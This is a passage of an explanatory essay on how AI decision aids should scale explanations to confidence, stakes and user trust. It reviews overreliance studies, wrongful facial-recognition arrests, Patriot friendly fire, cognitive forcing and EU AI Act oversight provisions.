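The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, had shown that he was not at the bank when someone presented a fraudulent cheque. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has yet to decide the facts. Almost two years earlier, the Post had found arrests made without corroboration at the detective's department, in Florence, and at others.

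Other cases have ended in payments. Woodbridge, New Jersey, paid Nijeer Parks $300,000 without admitting fault, after police arrested him even though DNA and fingerprints pointed to someone else. A Louisiana sheriff's office paid Randal Reid $200,000 after he spent nearly a week in jail, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

Under Detroit's rules and the Kentucky ruling, an officer needs independent evidence whether the match score is 99% or 60%. In effect, high reported confidence can't make a minimal explanation enough for an arrest.

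### What such cases leave out

These cases are known because something went wrong, so they show how people can accept an error but not how often they do. If an officer receives a "93% match" but drops the lead after finding that the man lives 300 miles away, nobody has a reason to sue. Fifteen wrongful arrests would mean that police accepted half of the errors if they had received 30 false matches, but one in a thousand if they had received 15,000.

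The 15 known arrests are also probably an undercount. The Post found that only seven states had a law explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose their use of face recognition, so a defendant may never learn of it. Fortune quotes a warning that people charged after a match and a lineup often face heavy pressure to plead guilty, and a guilty plea can permanently hide a mistake.

The Patriot record is better because it includes the number of coalition flights. But the public summaries omit how often crews saw a false missile symbol and held fire, and an overreliance rate can't be calculated without that count. The Defense Science Board also says there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. Police departments could measure their own overreliance rate by logging every match, including those that officers checked and dropped, but few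 keep records of how they use the software.

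## Tests of systems that adapt the explanation to the case

An inquiry can establish afterwards which reports needed a closer look, but a designer has to decide in advance how much to show. An obvious rule is to be brief when the system is confident and detailed when it is unsure:

1. The system makes a decision and works out its confidence.
2. If its confidence is at or above a threshold, such as 90%, it shows a minimal explanation.
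3. If its confidence is below the threshold, it shows a detailed explanation.
4. The user accepts the decision, checks it or overrides it.

Suppose gunmen are hiding in a cellar that the scout found locked. The scout's software doesn't lower its confidence when it finds a locked door, so it reports "Safe, 95% confident: no armed people on camera." Because 95% is above the threshold, the teammate never sees the log that mentions the cellar. She would have seen it if the scout had reported 85%, so the flaw that made the scout too confident also hid the evidence from her.

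The table applies the rule to the two scouts from the first example, each of which called 350 buildings safe.

| | Calibrated scout | Overconfident scout |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 200 reports with a minimal explanation | 10 | 50 |
| Errors among the 150 reports with a detailed explanation | 40 | 60 |

With the calibrated scout, the teammate gets 200 fewer detailed explanations under the rule and still gets one for 40 of the 50 errors. With the overconfident scout, she gets one for only 60 of the 110 errors. With a threshold above 95%, she would get a detailed explanation for every error, but also for every correct report.

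### Tests of the threshold rule

Experiments have given the rule little support so far. The adaptive explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested made people less willing to follow the AI when it was unsure, but did not make them more accurate. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a simpler version, in which everyone saw an explanation and one group also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. That group did not do significantly better than people who saw the explanation alone.

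Extra detail may not make people more careful, even when the system is unsure. In the fact-checking experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, when the AI's certainty was low, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at an average of 5.68 out of 7, whether they had seen an explanation of the AI's uncertainty or no explanation.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, calculated what would happen if a system acted alone when confident. Twenty students had each solved ten visual puzzles with an AI that showed the probability it gave each possible answer. The AI was right about six of the ten. The researchers applied a rule that took the AI's answer if its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer.

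The rule would have raised the number of correct answers from 121 to 139 out of 200 by stopping students from rejecting good advice. But it would have corrected only 25 of the AI's 80 errors, while the students had corrected 30 without it. (The counts are calculated from the reported percentages.)

A second experiment, on logic questions from a law school admission test, poses a bigger problem for the threshold rule. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the rule would have treated many of its errors as safe. Each group had 20 students, and the AI was again right on about six in ten questions.

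| What students saw with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | AI errors corrected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here, detailed explanations helped people follow good advice and correct errors. The AI probably made many of those errors with high confidence, but the paper doesn't report the high-confidence errors separately. The gain in overall accuracy was statistically significant. The gain in corrected errors is less certain, because the paper gives identical test statistics for both results, which suggests a copying mistake. On the visual puzzles, students who saw a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI help, although the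 differences between groups were not significant. A written argument is probably easier to check against a written question than against a pattern of shapes.

### Adapting to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason varied the help according to the user's trust instead of the system's confidence. A warning could therefore appear even when the system was confident but wrong, as long as the user's trust was high.

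Participants worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Lay people answered science questions, some with a calibrated AI and others with an overconfident one. When the overconfident AI reported 95% confidence, it was right about 80% of the time, judging by how the researchers generated its answers. Doctors used a calibrated AI to diagnose patients from lists of symptoms.

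The doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. The researchers tried four kinds of help:

| Help | Given when trust was | Effect at those moments |
|---|---|---|
| Three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer | Below 5 | Underreliance fell by 13–31%, accuracy rose by 10–19% |
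| One or two reasons the answer might be wrong | Above 8 | Overreliance fell by 10–23%, accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| "The AI is thinking" for 10 seconds before the advice | Below 5 | No clear benefit |
| A compulsory 10-second pause after the advice | Above 8 | Overreliance fell |

(The ranges cover lay people with each assistant and doctors. The researchers tested the delays only on lay people with the calibrated assistant.)

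Showing the same explanations every time did not work as well. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate. Among lay people using the calibrated assistant, these explanations increased underreliance when trust was low, perhaps because people saw many misleading explanations and stopped believing any of them. Constant counter-explanations helped less than occasional ones. When people had high trust in the overconfident assistant, they did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no explanation.

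Giving supporting explanations only when trust was low helped most with the overconfident assistant, where trust was low most often. With the calibrated assistants, decisions were most accurate when users received supporting explanations at low trust and counter-explanations at high trust.

These comparisons are uncertain for two reasons. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, but the help people received could affect when their trust rose or fell, so the low-trust moments in one group may not be comparable to those in another. Users also had to wait 15 seconds whenever a supporting explanation appeared, so some of the benefit may have come from the wait.

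A final experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. It answered each question ten times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed. Adapting to trust reduced overreliance at high trust from 56.4% to 42.4%, and underreliance at low trust from 65.1% to 44.4%. But the counter-explanation had to come from an attempt that reached the other answer. If all ten attempts agreed on a wrong answer, confidence was 100% and there was no counter-explanation to show, so this system too could not counter the most confident errors.

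Most systems also have no measure of how much their users trust them. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the history of each session, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with users' own ratings, and no method was good at identifying moments of very high or low trust. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which seldom happens at work.

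### Learning what to show

Software can also learn from experience which explanations help. Feng and Boyd-Graber tested this in *Learning to Explain Selectively* (2022), using a trivia game that rewards players for answering before seeing the whole question. For each question, a program chose one of 20 combinations of explanations, which could include highlighted words, similar past questions and alternative answers. It took into account the AI's confidence and the player's record, and adjusted its choices according to how well the player did.

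Players with selected explanations had the highest average scores of any human players with AI help. Their advantage over players shown every explanation was clear among the 20 experts but slight among the 20 amateurs. The amateurs were divided among five versions of the game, an average of four people each, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. The program needed about 60 questions before its choice of explanations stabilized. The paper reports which explanations the program came to favor, but not whether it showed fewer when the AI was confident.

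In the two trivia tournaments run by Gor and colleagues, the players did some of the adapting themselves by muting AI teammates, which stopped them from answering on their own. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than they should have, when the agent might already have lost points for the team.

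Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, limited explanations to what people consider relevant. Their AI judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and highlighted the words that led to each judgment. The researchers used earlier participants' opinions to predict which words people would find irrelevant, such as "this", and greyed those out. Half of the AI's judgments were wrong.

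| Randomly chosen reviews | All words highlighted | Irrelevant words greyed out |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts followed | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Wrong verdicts followed | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Correct decisions | 74.6% | 81.8% |

(The first row follows from the other two.)

In this comparison, the shorter explanation led people to reject more wrong verdicts without rejecting more right ones, which few of the explanations in other experiments achieved. But when other participants judged a fixed set of 20 reviews, greying out words made no significant difference, and accuracy was slightly lower. An earlier experiment with 118 people and the same 20 reviews also found no improvement. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the cases.

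Greying out words also makes it harder to notice when the AI relies on something silly. For example, it counted "this" as a sign of a bad review, which someone trying to repair it would want to know. Yet participants felt they understood the AI better when they saw less of its reasoning.

### Explanations on request

A designer can let users choose how much explanation they see by showing a minimal explanation with a button for more. This protects users only if they press the button when they need to.

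In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and allocated real $10,000 loans with help from an AI that predicted the risk of default. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when one was available.

Some participants had a reason to avoid the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women or borrowers who weren't white. People who saw this were more likely to override its profitable recommendation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were keener to see the predictions but more likely to avoid the explanations. This difference nearly disappeared when the explanations contained no demographic information.

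A second experiment involved no conflict between money and fairness. The AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the two years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they would know to discount the rating if the AI had penalised the gap. But the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. Only when the researchers guided them through the logic did it rise, by 23.7%.

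This is a serious problem for explanations on request, because users with information the system lacks often benefit most from seeing its reasons. The teammate with a tip from a neighbour may decide she already knows enough and never open the log.

People seek more information when they see a benefit. In the fact-checking experiment, most participants who received no explanation opened all the documents, and in the maze experiments people paid more for an explanation when the task was harder. Chan's experiments do not establish whether high reported confidence makes people less likely to seek more information. It probably does for users like the participant who accepted any answer with a reported confidence above 85%.

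### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that users have to think before accepting its advice. *To Trust or to Think* tested three forms, in which people made a decision before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. The task was to make a meal healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The analysis included 199 people.

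| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing helped people resist the AI's errors, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy did not change, which implies that they also followed good advice slightly less often. The three forms of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly. When the researchers counted the choice of replacement as well as the choice of ingredient to replace, the reduction in overreliance was no longer significant.

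On meals the AI got wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking made significantly more correct decisions with cognitive forcing. The improvement among other people could have been due to chance, so safeguards of this kind may be least effective for the users who most need them.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments of violence risk. In the city-photo experiment, people chose an answer before seeing the AI's but still switched to 28% of the calibrated AI's wrong answers.

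The kind of thinking a design demands also seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most without adding mental effort, and doing both may have been worse than doing one. But people thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a designer who relied on user feedback would probably choose the less effective design.

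In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing in single sessions. Someone who has to answer the same question before every approval may soon answer it without thinking.

### Safeguards for confident cases

A designer could keep the threshold rule but pick some confident decisions at random for a full explanation and an independent check. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions at 99.5% confidence, 50 of them wrong, and auditors check 5% of the 10,000. They would examine 500 decisions and find two or three errors, so the audit would directly prevent very few. It would mainly measure how often confident decisions are wrong. At this rate, the system would have to make 32,000 confident decisions before auditors had the 1,600 outcomes needed to tell 99% accuracy from 99.5%. The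 auditors would have to determine for themselves whether each decision was right, because an explanation can look sound when the decision is wrong.

Random audits of this kind are still a proposal, but related tests suggest they could be useful. Anthropic planted a dangerous command in each session to measure how often people caught it. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Neither study shows whether occasional audits would keep people careful for months.

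The threshold could also depend on the stakes. Under the break-even formula, the confidence needed to skip an explanation rises with the harm an error would cause. An agent might rename a file at 90% confidence with one line of explanation, but give full reasons before deleting a database even at 99.9%. Many programmers say they already check risky requests more carefully, and Detroit police need independent evidence whatever the match score. These habits and rules aren't tests, so they don't show that a stakes-based threshold catches more errors than a fixed one. The system would also have to judge the stakes correctly. An agent that mistook the only copy of a dataset for a temporary folder would delete it after only a brief explanation.

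The case for regular calibration checks is stronger, because engineers can compare reported confidence with actual accuracy, and experiments show that inflated confidence leads people to accept more errors. Engineers need to check calibration separately under different conditions, which for Patriot would include heavy missile attacks and skies full of friendly aircraft. These checks would not prevent every harmful error, since the calibrated scout would pass them all and still send the teammate into 10 dangerous buildings.

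Some of these measures appear in European guidance and law. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to match the detail of explanations to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust in the system. It also asks them to indicate how reliable the output is and to let users request more detail. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, and to come with instructions that state their accuracy. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the risk of overreliance, and override or stop it. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these articles from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such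 as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Neither the agency's paper nor the two articles set a level of confidence above which a minimal explanation is enough.
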